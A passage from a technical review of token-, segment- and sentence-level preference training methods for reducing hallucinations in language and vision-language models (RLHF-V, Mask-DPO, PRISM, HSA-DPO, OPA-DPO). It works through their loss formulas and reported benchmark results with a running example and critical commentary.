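Yu and colleagues object that FDPO indicates what was wrong but not what would have been right. Suppose the model is about to write the year in the bridge answer, with probabilities of 60% for 1932, 30% for 1933 and 10% for 1931, the right year. Training on the mark halves the probability of 1932. If the freed probability goes to the other two years in proportion, 1931 rises to only 17.5%, while 1933, which is also wrong, rises to 52.5% and becomes the most probable year.

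The objection is weaker when the model can leave the error out. If a description mentions a dog that isn't in the picture, the model can remove the dog without replacing it. Of the corrections that Yu and colleagues collected, 41.2% concerned objects. Another 52.1% concerned positions, numbers, attributes or actions, where the object may well be in the picture and only a detail about it is wrong. A model trained on marks alone could avoid these errors too by omitting the detail, but its answers would be less informative.

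### RLHF-V: a corrected copy of the same response

Yu and colleagues collected answers to about 1,400 prompts from Muffin, a vision-language model with a 13-billion-parameter language component, and asked people to rewrite the wrong segments. The corrected responses averaged 64.4 words and 2.65 corrected segments. Each original response and its corrected copy form a preference pair.

Their argument for this format starts from the ways a preferred response can differ from a rejected one. Some differences matter to people, such as a correct date. Others are superficial patterns that happen to go with the preferred responses, such as a favourite word, and a model can learn them by mistake. The rest are ordinary variations in wording, from which the model learns nothing and which increase the amount of training data needed. Two independently written answers differ in all these ways, while an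 original and its corrected copy should differ almost only in the facts.

The loss is DPO with a new score for each response. Let $u$ be the set of unchanged tokens in a response and $c$ the set of tokens in its changed segments. Under a model $\pi$, the score is

$$s_\pi(y)=\frac{1}{N}\Big[\sum_{i\in u}\log\pi(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})+\gamma\sum_{i\in c}\log\pi(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})\Big],\qquad N=|u|+\gamma|c|,$$

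and the loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RLHF-V}}=-\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\tilde h(y_w)-\tilde h(y_l)]\big)\Big],\qquad \tilde h(y)=s_{\pi_\theta}(y)-s_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}(y).$$

Yu and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 5, so each changed token counts as much as five unchanged ones. Dividing by $N$ keeps longer responses from getting larger scores. In the bridge answer, three tokens change and 97 don't, so $N$ is $97 + 5 \times 3 = 112$. The changed tokens' share of the weight rises from 3% to about 13% ($15/112$).

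The remaining 87% has less influence than its size suggests because, as with the token edit under plain DPO, the text that the two responses share largely cancels. Most of the signal would therefore fall on the date even with $\gamma=1$, and the extra weight mainly reduces the relative influence of the tokens after the date. However, training on such near-identical pairs risks making both responses less probable.

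Dividing by $N$ also changes the scale of the loss. With $\beta=0.5$, each date token has a coefficient of 0.5 in plain DPO and $0.5\times5/112$, about 0.022, in the RLHF-V loss. A smaller coefficient ties the model less tightly to the reference model, so a comparison of the two losses at the same $\beta$ reflects this difference as well as the difference in relative weights.

### Where RLHF-V's improvement came from

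The RLHF-V abstract reports that the method reduced Muffin's hallucination rate by 34.8%. That figure covers only object errors, which fell from 33.6% of responses to 21.9%. The share of responses with any type of hallucination fell from 74.7% to 55.5%, a relative reduction of about 26%. Both results come from MHumanEval, a set of 146 image descriptions and questions on which human annotators marked the hallucinations.

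RLHF-V also includes changes unrelated to corrections. Before the preference training, Yu and colleagues fine-tuned Muffin on VQAv2, a large set of short questions about images, with answers written by people. They also stopped cropping images at random during training, since a crop can remove an object that the text mentions. With cropping, the hallucination rate for all types was 59.6% instead of 55.5%. Their other tests separate the effect of the question-answering data from that of the corrections.

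| Version | Objects (%) | Positions (%) | Numbers (%) | All types (%) | Faulty responses out of 146 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muffin | 33.6 | 16.4 | 26.0 | 74.7 | 109 |
| VQAv2 tuning only | 34.3 | 17.1 | 17.1 | 65.1 | 95 |
| VQAv2 tuning, then plain DPO on the corrections | 21.9 | 11.6 | 11.6 | 57.5 | 84 |
| Full RLHF-V | 21.9 | 7.5 | 14.4 | 55.5 | 81 |

Tuning on VQAv2 alone removed 14 of the 28 faulty responses that the full method removed, so half of the overall improvement needed no corrections. The question-answering data greatly reduced errors in numbers but not in objects or positions, which improved only when the corrections were added.

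The weighted loss added very little to plain DPO. The two versions differ by three responses out of 146, or about two percentage points, while the standard error of a single rate is about four points. Their rate of object errors, the headline figure, is the same. The weighted version did better on positions and worse on numbers. On MMHal-Bench, a set of 96 questions that MHumanEval also includes, it was ahead by two responses (52.1% to 54.2%). Plain DPO presumably does this well because it ran on edited pairs.

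On Object HalBench, a separate test of object errors in detailed descriptions, the share of faulty responses fell much further, from 50.5% to 12.2%. Results for informativeness were mixed. The score rose from 33.4 to 40.0 on MMHal-Bench, where GPT-4 rated the answers. On another test scored by GPT-4, conversation improved from 89.3 to 93.1, but detailed description fell from 79.7 to 75.3 and complex reasoning from 97.7 to 91.6.

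Yu and colleagues also claim that RLHF-V stops a model from adding objects just because they usually appear in such a scene, such as people in a street. They measured how much more often a model invents common objects in a typical scene than it does overall. The increase was 1.7 percentage points for RLHF-V, 5.0 for GPT-4V and 9.2 for LLaVA-1.5. But Muffin itself is missing from the comparison, so the training may not have caused the difference. RLHF-V also started from far lower rates. In living rooms, its rate rose by nearly half, from 5.5% to 8.0%, while LLaVA-1.5's rose by about two thirds, from 25.2% to 41.8%.

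### 200 corrections against 2,200 rankings

The strongest claim for corrections is that they reduce hallucinations with less data than rankings do. Yu and colleagues trained one copy of a model on 2,200 human rankings of whole responses from an earlier project, LLaVA-RLHF, and another on corrected responses. The second copy reached a similar hallucination rate with only 200 corrected responses, and its rate kept falling as they added more.

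An elevenfold saving in labels would be important, but the two runs differed in more than the type of label. People had corrected responses from Muffin, the model being trained, whereas the rankings came from a project built around a different model, with different prompts and annotators. The source of the responses alone can matter a great deal, as Gu and colleagues found when they trained on another model's answers. Label quality may also have differed. Yu and colleagues argue that annotators often disagree about which of two flawed responses is better, and that this disagreement had damaged existing ranking data.

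A corrected response and a ranking are also not equivalent units. With an average of 2.65 corrected segments each, 200 responses contain about 530 corrections, each supplying the right answer, and a correction may take longer to make than a ranking. A fair test would use the same annotators, model and prompts for both methods and compare the results for equal annotation time.

Evidence from other models is more limited. When Yu and colleagues used Muffin's corrected responses to train LLaVA, another vision-language model, the hallucination rate fell by only 5.9% in relative terms, compared with 26% for Muffin. This fits the idea that corrections work best on a model's own mistakes. Keeping the corrected text within the model's abilities also matters, since fine-tuning on GPT-4V's more detailed descriptions raised the hallucination rate to 75.3%.

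Later researchers have reused the weighted score. *CHiP* (Fu, Huangfu and colleagues, 2025) trained on a larger RLHF-V dataset of about 5,000 pairs and located the changes automatically. It treated any stretch of more than two tokens in the rejected response as hallucinated if that stretch was absent from the preferred one, so a single wrong word counts only together with its neighbours. Compared with DPO, CHiP reduced hallucinations on Object HalBench by 52.7% with Muffin and 55.5% with LLaVA-1.6. However, CHiP combines the segment score with a whole-response loss, a token-level term and a preference between the real image and a distorted one. The comparison with DPO changes all of these together, so it gives little evidence about the effect of the segment weights.

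### Mask-DPO: leaving sentences out of the comparison

Human corrections are expensive, and Yu and colleagues later turned to AI feedback in RLAIF-V. Mask-DPO uses no human labels on the responses. Llama 3.1 8B generates 32 answers to each of 8,046 questions, and a judge called ANAH-v2 gives every sentence one of four labels: no facts, no hallucination, contradictory or unverifiable. The first two count as correct and the last two as hallucinated. For each question, the answer with the highest share of correct sentences becomes the preferred response, and the one with the lowest share becomes the rejected response.

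Let $s_i$ be the $i$-th sentence of a response, with $a_i=0$ if it is correct and $a_i=1$ if it is hallucinated. The indicator $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. Mask-DPO computes one sum for the preferred response and another for the rejected one:

$$M_w=\sum_{i}\mathbb{1}[a_i=0]\,\log\frac{\pi_\theta(s_i\mid x,s_{<i})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(s_i\mid x,s_{<i})},\qquad M_l=\sum_{j}\mathbb{1}[a_j=1]\,\log\frac{\pi_\theta(s_j\mid x,s_{<j})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(s_j\mid x,s_{<j})}.$$

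The sentences in $M_w$ are those of the preferred response, and the sentences in $M_l$ those of the rejected one. The loss then has the same form as DPO:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Mask-DPO}}=-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma(\beta M_w-\beta M_l)\big].$$

If the bridge answer is the rejected response, only its faulty second sentence enters the loss. Training lowers the probability of all 20 tokens in that sentence, including 17 that are not wrong. Seven of those 17 belong to the supported claim about the building work. If the bridge answer is the preferred response, the mask excludes the faulty sentence, and training raises the probability of the other 80 tokens. The claim about the building work is therefore not reinforced.

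| Loss | Tokens it pushes down when the bridge answer is faulty text | Share of the weight on the wrong date | Does training show the right date? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO on two sampled answers | 100 | 3% | Only if the other answer contains it |
| FDPO with perfect marks | 3 | 100% | No |
| RLHF-V | 100, before shared text cancels | 13% | Yes |
| Mask-DPO | 20 | 15% | Only if the other answer contains it |

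Mask-DPO and RLHF-V put a similar share of the weight on the date, but Mask-DPO's two responses are separate samples, so almost nothing cancels and the 17 correct tokens take the full penalty. The objection to FDPO applies here too, because the preferred answer may not mention the opening date. A mask also removes the faulty sentence from the loss but not from the context, so training can still reward a later sentence based on the wrong date.

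### Fewer errors or fewer facts

Mask-DPO's main score is the share of sentences that the judge accepts. A sentence with no facts counts as correct, and under the mask, training also rewards it in a preferred response. The rise in correct sentences from 461 to 548 after training therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the responses contain more information. On the same questions, FactScore, which counts individual facts, went from 5.95 to 5.90 correct facts and from 21.29 to 18.59 incorrect ones.

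Gu and colleagues give an example of the problem. When they asked what a hei-tiki (a Māori neck pendant) is, the trained model mentioned its cultural importance several times and said that its exact purpose was not well documented. The reference document describes it as a fertility symbol and gives two theories about its meaning. Gu and colleagues checked the general quality of the text by measuring how well GPT-2, an older language model, could predict it. The text had become more predictable, which they took as a good sign, but generic text is also easier to predict.

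A test on 183 requests for biographies, a task outside the training data, shows a larger loss of content.

| Model | Correct facts | Incorrect facts | FactScore (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B before training | 16.83 | 31.57 | 30.29 |
| FactTune | 15.93 | 23.97 | 37.97 |
| Mask-DPO | 12.16 | 15.24 | 39.39 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, untrained | 23.58 | 31.59 | 40.47 |

Mask-DPO halved the number of incorrect facts but also removed more than a quarter of the correct ones. FactTune, an earlier method that applies plain DPO to whole responses, scored only 1.4 points lower and kept nearly all the correct facts. Which model is better depends on how much a user minds a missing fact compared with a false one. Gu and colleagues report no biography result for plain DPO trained on their own pairs, so the mask's effect on this task is unknown.

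The training had mixed effects on other skills. Scores on MATH, a set of competition problems, fell from 52.7 to 47.7, and scores on two programming tests fell slightly. Scores rose on a test of school mathematics and a test of graduate-level science.

### How far the training generalises

None of the test topics appeared in Mask-DPO's training data, so the improvement cannot come from memorised answers. Gu and colleagues also found that, for a fixed number of training questions, covering more topics helped more than asking more questions about each topic. With 2,682 questions, the score was 69.03% when each question came from a different topic and 65.04% when three questions shared each topic. With 5,364 questions, the score was 73.03% for the wider selection of topics and 71.56% for the narrower one.

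To explain this, they hypothesise that a model stores related topics close together, that it hallucinates when it mixes up neighbouring topics, and that training on one topic also sharpens the boundaries around nearby ones. To test this, they used Llama's internal representations to split the training topics into a half near the test topics and a half far from them. Llama scored 73.43% after training on the near half and 68.94% after training on the far half. When they used other models' representations to make the split, the difference was less than one point. InternLM2, a second model, showed the same pattern with smaller differences.

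Two random halves gave Llama 70.60% and 71.11%, so choosing nearby topics improved the result by a little over two points compared with choosing at random. This is useful to someone who can choose what to label, but it is weaker evidence for the full hypothesis, because nearby topics might help for a simpler reason, such as similar questions requiring similar kinds of caution.

Another experiment tested whether training changes what a model knows or only which of its possible answers it gives most often. If training only made good answers more frequent, the untrained model should catch up when the judge picks the best of many answers. With one answer each, the untrained model scored 47.79% and the trained one 70.67%. With the best of 256, they scored 80.98% and 94.09%. Gu and colleagues conclude that training changed the model's internal knowledge, since the gap did not close. But the gap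 shrank from 23 points to 13, and a judge that rewards sentences without facts can score the trained model's style higher however many answers are sampled. The untrained model needed only 16 attempts to reach 73.38%, above the trained model's single-answer score. FDPO likewise performed about as well as choosing the best of 16 descriptions.

Gu and colleagues consider sentences too coarse and expect better results from labels on clauses or phrases, but when they wrote, they knew of no detector that could supply such labels. Span detectors such as SOPO now can for document-based answers, but a finer mask depends on how accurately the detector marks errors, and SOPO still misses much of the text that people marked in RAGTruth. With a span mask, training would reward every error the detector missed in a preferred response, whereas a sentence mask would exclude the whole sentence if the judge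 noticed anything wrong in it.

### Token weights without marked errors

Some methods give tokens different weights in DPO without labels marking which ones are wrong. Gu and colleagues tried two on their own pairs, and both scored well below the sentence mask. TDPO, which controls how far the model moves from the reference model token by token, reached 70.95%, slightly above plain DPO. SePO, which selects tokens using another model's estimates of their value, fell to 58.45%, perhaps because that model had not been trained on factual questions.

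Newer methods derive the token weights from the model itself. In *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) prompt the model to compare the two responses as a judge. They then give more weight to the tokens it attends to, and report gains on three tests of general chat quality.

Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues (2026), in *GAW-PO*, instead ask what else the model would lose if training pushed a token down. For each token $t$ in the rejected response, they compute the gradient $g_t$, the direction in which the model's parameters would have to change to make the token more probable. They compare it with the corresponding gradient for the preferred response, $g_{\text{pair}}$, and with the average gradient for all preferred responses, $g_{\text{global}}$:

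$$s_t=\max\big(\langle g_t,g_{\text{pair}}\rangle,\ \langle g_t,g_{\text{global}}\rangle\big),\qquad w_t=\sigma\!\left(-\frac{s_t}{\max_{t'}|s_{t'}|}\right).$$

The dot product $\langle\cdot,\cdot\rangle$ is large when two gradients point the same way. Lowering the probability of such a rejected token would also make the preferred response less probable, so the token gets a smaller weight $w_t$ in the DPO sum. The formula keeps the weight of every rejected token between 0.27 and 0.73, so all of them are still penalized to some degree. Tokens in the preferred response keep a weight of 1.

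GAW-PO beat plain DPO by an average of 0.97 points across 11 tests of mathematics, reasoning, coding and question answering. Those tasks differ from removing invented details in long answers, and the method includes no check of whether a statement is true. If both responses gave the same wrong date for the bridge, the two gradients would probably agree at those tokens. GAW-PO would then protect the date in the rejected response, while the loss raised its probability in the preferred one.

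### PRISM: less confidence in doubtful training text

A model can also learn errors before preference training, during supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains it to reproduce example answers word for word. If the bridge answer is one of those examples, ordinary SFT teaches the model to write "4 June 1932" with more confidence. *PRISM* (Xu, Zheng and Song, 2026) tries to limit this by labelling the spans in the example answers that state facts and giving each sentence a risk score from 0 (well supported) to 1.

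A sentence also takes on the risk of any sentence it directly relies on, if that risk is higher. This deals with a case that a local edit misses: if a later sentence of the bridge answer builds on the year 1932, its facts become risky too. Let $\rho_t$ be the resulting risk for token $t$ and $p_t$ the probability that the model gives to that token of the example answer. PRISM adds a penalty to the usual SFT loss:

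$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}+\lambda\,\frac{1}{N_{\text{fact}}}\sum_t\alpha_t\big[-\log(1-p_t)\big].$$

$N_{\text{fact}}$ is the number of tokens in fact spans and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The weight $\alpha_t$ equals $\rho_t$ if the token lies in a fact span and passes two checks, and is 0 otherwise. The token must already be the model's first choice. It must also remain the first choice if its probability dropped to $p_t(1-\rho_t)$ and the other tokens shared the difference in proportion. With $q_t$ as the probability of the runner-up, this means

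$$p_t(1-\rho_t)\ \ge\ q_t\,\frac{1-p_t(1-\rho_t)}{1-p_t}.$$

Suppose the model gives "1932" a probability of 80% and its runner-up 15%. With a risk of 0.3, these probabilities become 56% and 33%, so the token meets the condition and the penalty applies. With a risk of 0.5, they become 40% and 45%, and the penalty switches off. At a risk of 1, the condition always fails. Xu and colleagues intend riskier tokens to receive stronger penalties, but under these formulas the riskiest tokens receive none, and the ordinary SFT loss still trains the model to produce them.

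Where the penalty does apply, it limits how confident the model becomes in a token. SFT pushes the token's probability up in proportion to $1-p_t$, while the penalty pushes it down in proportion to $p_t$. With a risk of 0.3, the recommended $\lambda$ of 0.1 and half of the answer's tokens inside fact spans, the two balance at a probability of about 94%, whereas SFT alone would keep pushing towards 100%.

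FDPO, RLHF-V and Mask-DPO use judgments of what a model has written to lower the probability of the bad parts. PRISM needs no rejected response or reference model, and it still trains the model on the doubtful text, but less strongly. It shares FDPO's limitation that the freed probability goes to whatever text was already likely under the model. Because the risk score applies to the whole sentence, PRISM would penalize the supported claim about the building work along with the date.

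PRISM's measured gains over ordinary SFT are small. Xu and colleagues averaged scores on three factual tests, one of whether an answer agrees with a supplied text and two with short questions that the model answers from retrieved passages. PRISM raised the average from 74.01 to 74.49 for Qwen3-4B, from 72.98 to 75.73 for Qwen3-8B and from 71.47 to 72.91 for Llama 3.1 8B. NOVA, which filters out training examples that are unfamiliar to the model, was within 0.14 points of PRISM on Qwen3-4B. SEAL, which teaches the model to reject doubtful tokens, was within 0.7 points on Qwen3-8B.

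The strength of the penalty had no consistent effect. On Qwen3-4B, the factual average was 73.65 with $\lambda=0.01$, 74.49 with 0.1, 73.81 with 0.5 and 74.10 with 1.0. Two of the four settings did worse than ordinary SFT. Scores on an instruction-following test rose from 53.4 to 63.4 between the two smallest settings, then fell to 51.8. Swings this large suggest that results vary a good deal between training runs, so a half-point gain on the factual tests could easily be noise.

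## Rewriting a sentence or the whole response

To edit a wrong date in place, a corrector must find the exact words and leave everything else unchanged. It is easier to flag the faulty sentence and have a model rewrite the answer, but the correction then covers more text than the error. In *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucination in Large Vision Language Models*, Xiao, Huang and colleagues (2024) used the second approach with hallucination severity-aware DPO (HSA-DPO).

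### How HSA-DPO builds its pairs

LLaVA-1.5, the vision-language model being trained, first writes answers that are likely to contain errors. Some are detailed descriptions of photographs from Visual Genome, a collection with written annotations of the objects in each image, their attributes and their positions. Others respond to questions that require reasoning about an image. GPT-4 checks the descriptions using the annotations, and GPT-4V, which accepts images as input, checks the other answers.

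Both checkers work sentence by sentence. They classify each hallucination as an object, attribute or relationship error, give a reason, and score its severity. An error in a minor detail gets 1 point, a noticeable error that leaves the scene understandable gets 2, and an error that fundamentally changes the viewer's understanding of the scene gets 3.

Xiao and colleagues use these labels to train an open model, InternVL-Chat-Plus-v1.2, to write the same kind of verdict. This detector then checks further answers, and LLaVA-1.5-13B rewrites each one using the detector's findings. The rewrite becomes the preferred response and the original the rejected one. HSA-DPO therefore detects errors in single sentences, but it makes corrections and assigns credit at the level of the whole response.

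The detector did well for an open model. On MHaluBench, a public test of claims about images, it had an average F1 of 85.5 across faulty and clean claims, compared with 81.6 for GPT-4V with additional visual tools. On a test that Xiao and colleagues labelled themselves, its F1 was 88.2, compared with 74.4 for GPT-4V with two examples in its prompt. GPT-4V caught 98.7% of the faulty segments in that test, but only 59.7% of the segments it flagged were faulty. When the detector also had to name the type of error, it was right 74.3% of the time.

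The pipeline is also cheap. Xiao and colleagues put the cost of 16,000 pairs at \$600, compared with \$1,600 for GPT-4V labels and \$4,800 for human labels. Their figure for human labels assumes at least 20 seconds per example, which may be too low for a correction, since Fu and colleagues' annotators took more than five times as long to fix a caption without marks.

### What the severity weight does

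Plain DPO treats a wrong colour and an invented person alike. To change this, HSA-DPO averages the severity scores $s_j$ of the $T$ sentences in the rejected response, counting clean sentences as 0, and multiplies the rejected response's term in the loss by the result:

$$S=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{j=1}^{T}s_j,\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{HSA}}=-\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[h(y_w)-S\,h(y_l)]\big)\Big].$$

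Here $h$ has the same meaning as in DPO. Xiao and colleagues say that responses with more severe hallucinations receive stronger penalties.

Suppose the detector rates the wrong bridge date a major error. One sentence scores 3 and the other four score 0, so $S=3/5=0.6$. At the start of training, plain DPO lowers the probability of the rejected response with a strength of $\beta/2$, while HSA-DPO does so with a strength of $0.6\,\beta/2$. HSA-DPO therefore penalizes this major error 40% less than plain DPO, which ignores severity.

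The weight exceeds 1 only when the errors average more than one point per sentence. In a five-sentence answer, this takes at least six points, such as two major errors. Longer answers lower the weight, so the same wrong date in a ten-sentence answer would give a weight of only 0.3. The claim about severity therefore holds when comparing rejected responses of equal length, where a major error counts three times as much as a minor one, but not relative to plain DPO, which penalizes most lightly flawed answers more heavily. A small weight also makes the gap in the loss grow more slowly during training, so the weaker push lasts longer.

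A weight other than 1 also changes how training affects text that the two responses share. In plain DPO, the terms for an identical opening cancel exactly. With $S=0.6$, 40% of the upward push on the opening remains, so training makes it more probable. With $S=1.2$, the downward push is larger than the upward one, so training makes the opening less probable even though it is correct. As in FDPO, the term $\beta\log Z(x)$ doesn't cancel either.

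### How much each part of HSA-DPO contributes

Xiao and colleagues tested the trained models on Object HalBench, as Yu and colleagues had, and on AMBER, a set of 1,004 annotated images. Both benchmarks measure the share of descriptions with object errors. AMBER also measures coverage, the proportion of annotated objects that a description mentions.

| Training of LLaVA-1.5 | Object HalBench, faulty responses (%) | AMBER, faulty responses (%) | AMBER, coverage (%) |
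|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.3 | 36.4 | 51.0 |
| Rewrites without the detector | 42.1 | 32.4 | 52.1 |
| Coarse feedback from GPT-4V | 17.0 | 27.3 | 53.6 |
| Detector and rewrites, plain DPO | 6.7 | 15.5 | 47.8 |
| Full HSA-DPO | 5.3 | 13.4 | 47.3 |

These results correspond to relative reductions of 89% on Object HalBench and 63% on AMBER. The paper's abstract gives 76.3% and 36.1%, which do not match its table.

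The detector made the largest difference. When the rewriting model was not told which sentences were wrong, LLaVA-1.5 learned almost nothing from the resulting pairs. Sentence-level feedback also did much better than coarse feedback. However, the model trained on coarse feedback mentioned about six percentage points more of the objects in AMBER's images, so some of the sentence-level model's advantage may come from naming fewer things.

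The severity weight contributed little. With Object HalBench's usual 300 test images, the gain over plain DPO is four responses. The gain may also have nothing to do with severity. If most weights were below 1, HSA-DPO pushed rejected responses down less than plain DPO did, and a weight of 0.6 for every pair might have worked just as well. Xiao and colleagues compare the severity weight only with plain DPO, so their results can't show whether the gain came from severity or from lower weights overall.

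Training helped most with errors about which objects exist and how many there are, and least with errors about relationships and actions, which were rare in the training pairs. Its effect on general ability is uncertain. Xiao and colleagues report that the score on LLaVA-Bench, a test of open-ended answers about images, rose from 72.5 to 80.5. Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025) compared the same models in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO*. HSA-DPO again scored 80.5, but LLaVA-1.5-13B without this training scored 82.9.

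### Why a large rewrite is hard to learn

As in the bridge example, a rewrite changes style along with facts, and the loss rewards both changes. A more basic problem is that the model being trained might almost never have written the new text itself.

DPO's equation for the hidden reward shows why this matters. Solved for the best possible model $\pi^*$, it becomes

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

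Dividing the expression for the preferred response by the one for the rejected response removes $Z(x)$:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_w\mid x)}{\pi^*(y_l\mid x)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\;e^{(r_w-r_l)/\beta}.$$

Training multiplies the reference model's odds of one response over another by a factor that depends on their difference in reward. If those odds are tiny, even a clearly better response stays improbable.

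Suppose that each new token is half as probable under the reference model as the token it replaces, and that the probabilities of the other tokens don't change. With $n$ new tokens, the corrected response starts out $2^{-n}$ times as probable as the original. It becomes equally probable only if the difference in reward reaches $\beta n\log 2$. At that difference, the chance that a person prefers the correction is $2^{\beta n}/(1+2^{\beta n})$ in the preference model behind DPO. The table applies this to the bridge answer with $\beta=0.1$, the value that Yang and colleagues use.

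| Correction | New tokens | Starting odds against the corrected response | Preference needed for equal probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token edit | 3 | 8 to 1 | 55% |
| Sentence rewrite | 20 | About a million to 1 | 80% |
| Full rewrite | 100 | About $10^{30}$ to 1 | 99.9% |

A token edit needs only a slight preference, while a full rewrite needs a nearly unanimous one. This difference depends on how unfamiliar the new text is to the model, as well as on its length. If the model had written the rewrite itself, the new tokens would be about as probable as the old ones, and the odds would start near even however many tokens were new.

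A dataset usually contains one label per pair, which amounts to a preference of 100%, so in principle DPO could keep raising the corrected response's probability indefinitely. In practice, the push soon fades. If training makes each token of the full rewrite 50% more probable and leaves the original answer's probability unchanged, $\beta h(y_w)$ is about 4 and the push has shrunk to roughly 3% of its initial strength. The loss is then close to zero, but each token is still only three quarters as probable as its counterpart in the original. The whole rewrite is therefore about $3\times10^{-13}$ times as probable as the original, so the model will almost never produce it.

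Yang and colleagues argue that DPO can never learn a response that has almost no probability under the reference model, because a model that gave it any real probability would incur an unlimited penalty for leaving the reference. That is the extreme case, and language models give every possible text some probability, so the difficulty is a matter of degree. Yang and colleagues also use "on-policy" loosely, for any response that is reasonably probable under the reference model, whoever wrote it.

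They tested the argument on 200 of LLaVA-1.5's responses that GPT-4V had revised substantially. After plain DPO, the average log-probability of the tokens in the revised responses had hardly changed.

### Imitating GPT-4V

Supervised fine-tuning is not constrained by a reference model and can make any text more probable. In 2023, Yu and colleagues fine-tuned their model to imitate GPT-4V's detailed image descriptions. Object errors then appeared in 45.2% of responses, compared with 21.9% for RLHF-V, and were more common than in Muffin without this fine-tuning.

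GPT-4V could detect details that the smaller model could not. Training on GPT-4V's descriptions may have taught the smaller model to include that many details without teaching it to detect them. So if a correction is unfamiliar to a model, the model may hardly learn it through DPO, and imitating it may teach the model to guess.

### OPA-DPO: fine-tuning before the comparison

Yang and colleagues combine the two kinds of training in on-policy alignment DPO (OPA-DPO). LLaVA-1.5 answers 4,800 prompts about images. GPT-4V reads each answer with the image and an approximate ideal answer, scores every sentence, and changes the faulty ones as little as possible. Yang and colleagues then fine-tune the original model on both the revised and the ideal answers, and use the fine-tuned model instead of the original as the reference model for DPO. This gives the corrected text a much higher $\pi_{\text{ref}}$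 in the equation for $\pi^*$.

The revisions stay closer to the model's own writing than a new GPT-4V description would, though they are not always small. In one example, LLaVA-1.5 describes a man playing a video game in a living room. GPT-4V replaces the potted plant in that description with a vase with flowers and adds a sentence about Christmas decorations that the answer had left out.

The DPO stage trains the model to prefer both the revised and the ideal answer to the original. To encourage the model to use the image, it also includes a term that compares the same answer paired with the real image and with a copy in which 30% of the pixels are masked. Tests on AMBER with and without the fine-tuning stage show how the stages combine.

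| Training | 7B, faulty responses (%) | 7B, coverage (%) | 13B, faulty responses (%) | 13B, coverage (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.7 | 51.6 | 31.8 | 51.9 |
| Fine-tuning only | 23.2 | 52.8 | 21.4 | 54.1 |
| DPO stage only | 22.6 | 48.0 | 27.5 | 50.4 |
| Both stages | 11.6 | 47.9 | 12.8 | 48.3 |

In the model with 7 billion parameters (7B), adding fine-tuning to the DPO stage halved the rate of faulty responses while coverage stayed the same, so the gain did not come from mentioning fewer objects. Fine-tuning alone raised coverage, and only the DPO stage lowered it.

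Yang and colleagues attribute the improvement to DPO working better after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning reduces hallucinations by itself, so a fairer check is whether DPO removes a larger share of the remaining errors when it follows fine-tuning. Three of four comparisons support their explanation. On AMBER, DPO removed 35% of the 7B model's faulty responses without fine-tuning and 50% after it. For the 13B model, the share rose from 14% to 40%. On Object HalBench, it rose from 36% to 48% for the 13B model but fell from 59% to 54% for the 7B model.

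Yang and colleagues also measured the KL divergence between the models, which is zero when two models give every next token the same probability, and the results support the same conclusion. On the 200 revised responses, plain DPO moved the 7B model by an average of 0.039. When fine-tuning came first, it moved the model by 0.276, and the DPO stage that followed moved it by only 0.025. Fine-tuning made the corrected text available, and DPO then made comparatively small adjustments.

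OPA-DPO also weights each sentence by GPT-4V's scores. Yang and colleagues want training to concentrate on the errors, but their published table gives more weight to correct sentences, with 2.5 for a sentence without errors and 1.0 for one that is totally wrong. Removing both this weighting and a similar one for the image term raised the 7B model's rate of faulty responses on AMBER only from 11.6% to 12.6%. As with HSA-DPO, the choice of training pairs mattered much more than the weights.

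HSA-DPO is a difficult case for the theory. Yang and colleagues class its corrections as off-policy, yet it reached 13.4% on AMBER without a fine-tuning stage, close to OPA-DPO's 12.8% for the 13B model. This is probably because LLaVA-1.5-13B wrote the corrections, so their wording was already familiar. When Xiao and colleagues trained a different model, Qwen-VL-Chat, on rewrites of its answers, plain DPO reduced its faulty responses on Object HalBench by 60%, compared with 86% for LLaVA-1.5.

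### When the two responses are too alike

A very small correction avoids unfamiliar text but brings back the risk that both responses become less probable. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement, in which training reduces both the loss and the average log-probability of the preferred responses.

A single training step shows how this is possible. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the two log-probabilities. DPO moves the parameters along $g_w-g_l$. For a small step, the two log-probabilities change in proportion to

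$$\Delta_w=\lVert g_w\rVert^2-\langle g_w,g_l\rangle,\qquad \Delta_l=\langle g_w,g_l\rangle-\lVert g_l\rVert^2.$$

Suppose that $\lVert g_w\rVert^2=1$, $\lVert g_l\rVert^2=2$ and $\langle g_w,g_l\rangle=1.2$. The log-probability of the preferred response then changes by −0.2 and that of the rejected one by −0.8. The gap between them grows by 0.6, as DPO is designed to do, but the preferred response becomes less probable. Lowering the probability of the rejected response also lowers that of the preferred one because the model represents them similarly.

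Razin and colleagues demonstrated the effect with single words. They took prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement, fine-tuned each model on the preferred answers, and ran DPO on one prompt at a time. When they trained OLMo-1B, a small open model, to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as little as 0.01 during training, on average over ten runs. Much of the lost probability went to "Yes". When they trained Llama 3 8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell from 0.98 to 0.39, and "No" was among the words that became more likely.

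The opposite meaning gains probability because training moves the model along the difference between its representations of the two words. "No" and "Never" share the meaning of refusal, which largely disappears when one representation is subtracted from the other. The remainder may point towards an unrelated word or even towards "Yes". Correcting 1932 to 1931 could similarly shift probability from both years to a third, although Razin and colleagues did not test factual corrections.

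For longer responses, they measure similarity with a score that has the same form as $\Delta_w$ with its sign reversed. If $H_w$ and $H_l$ are the sums of the model's internal representations over the tokens of each response, the score is

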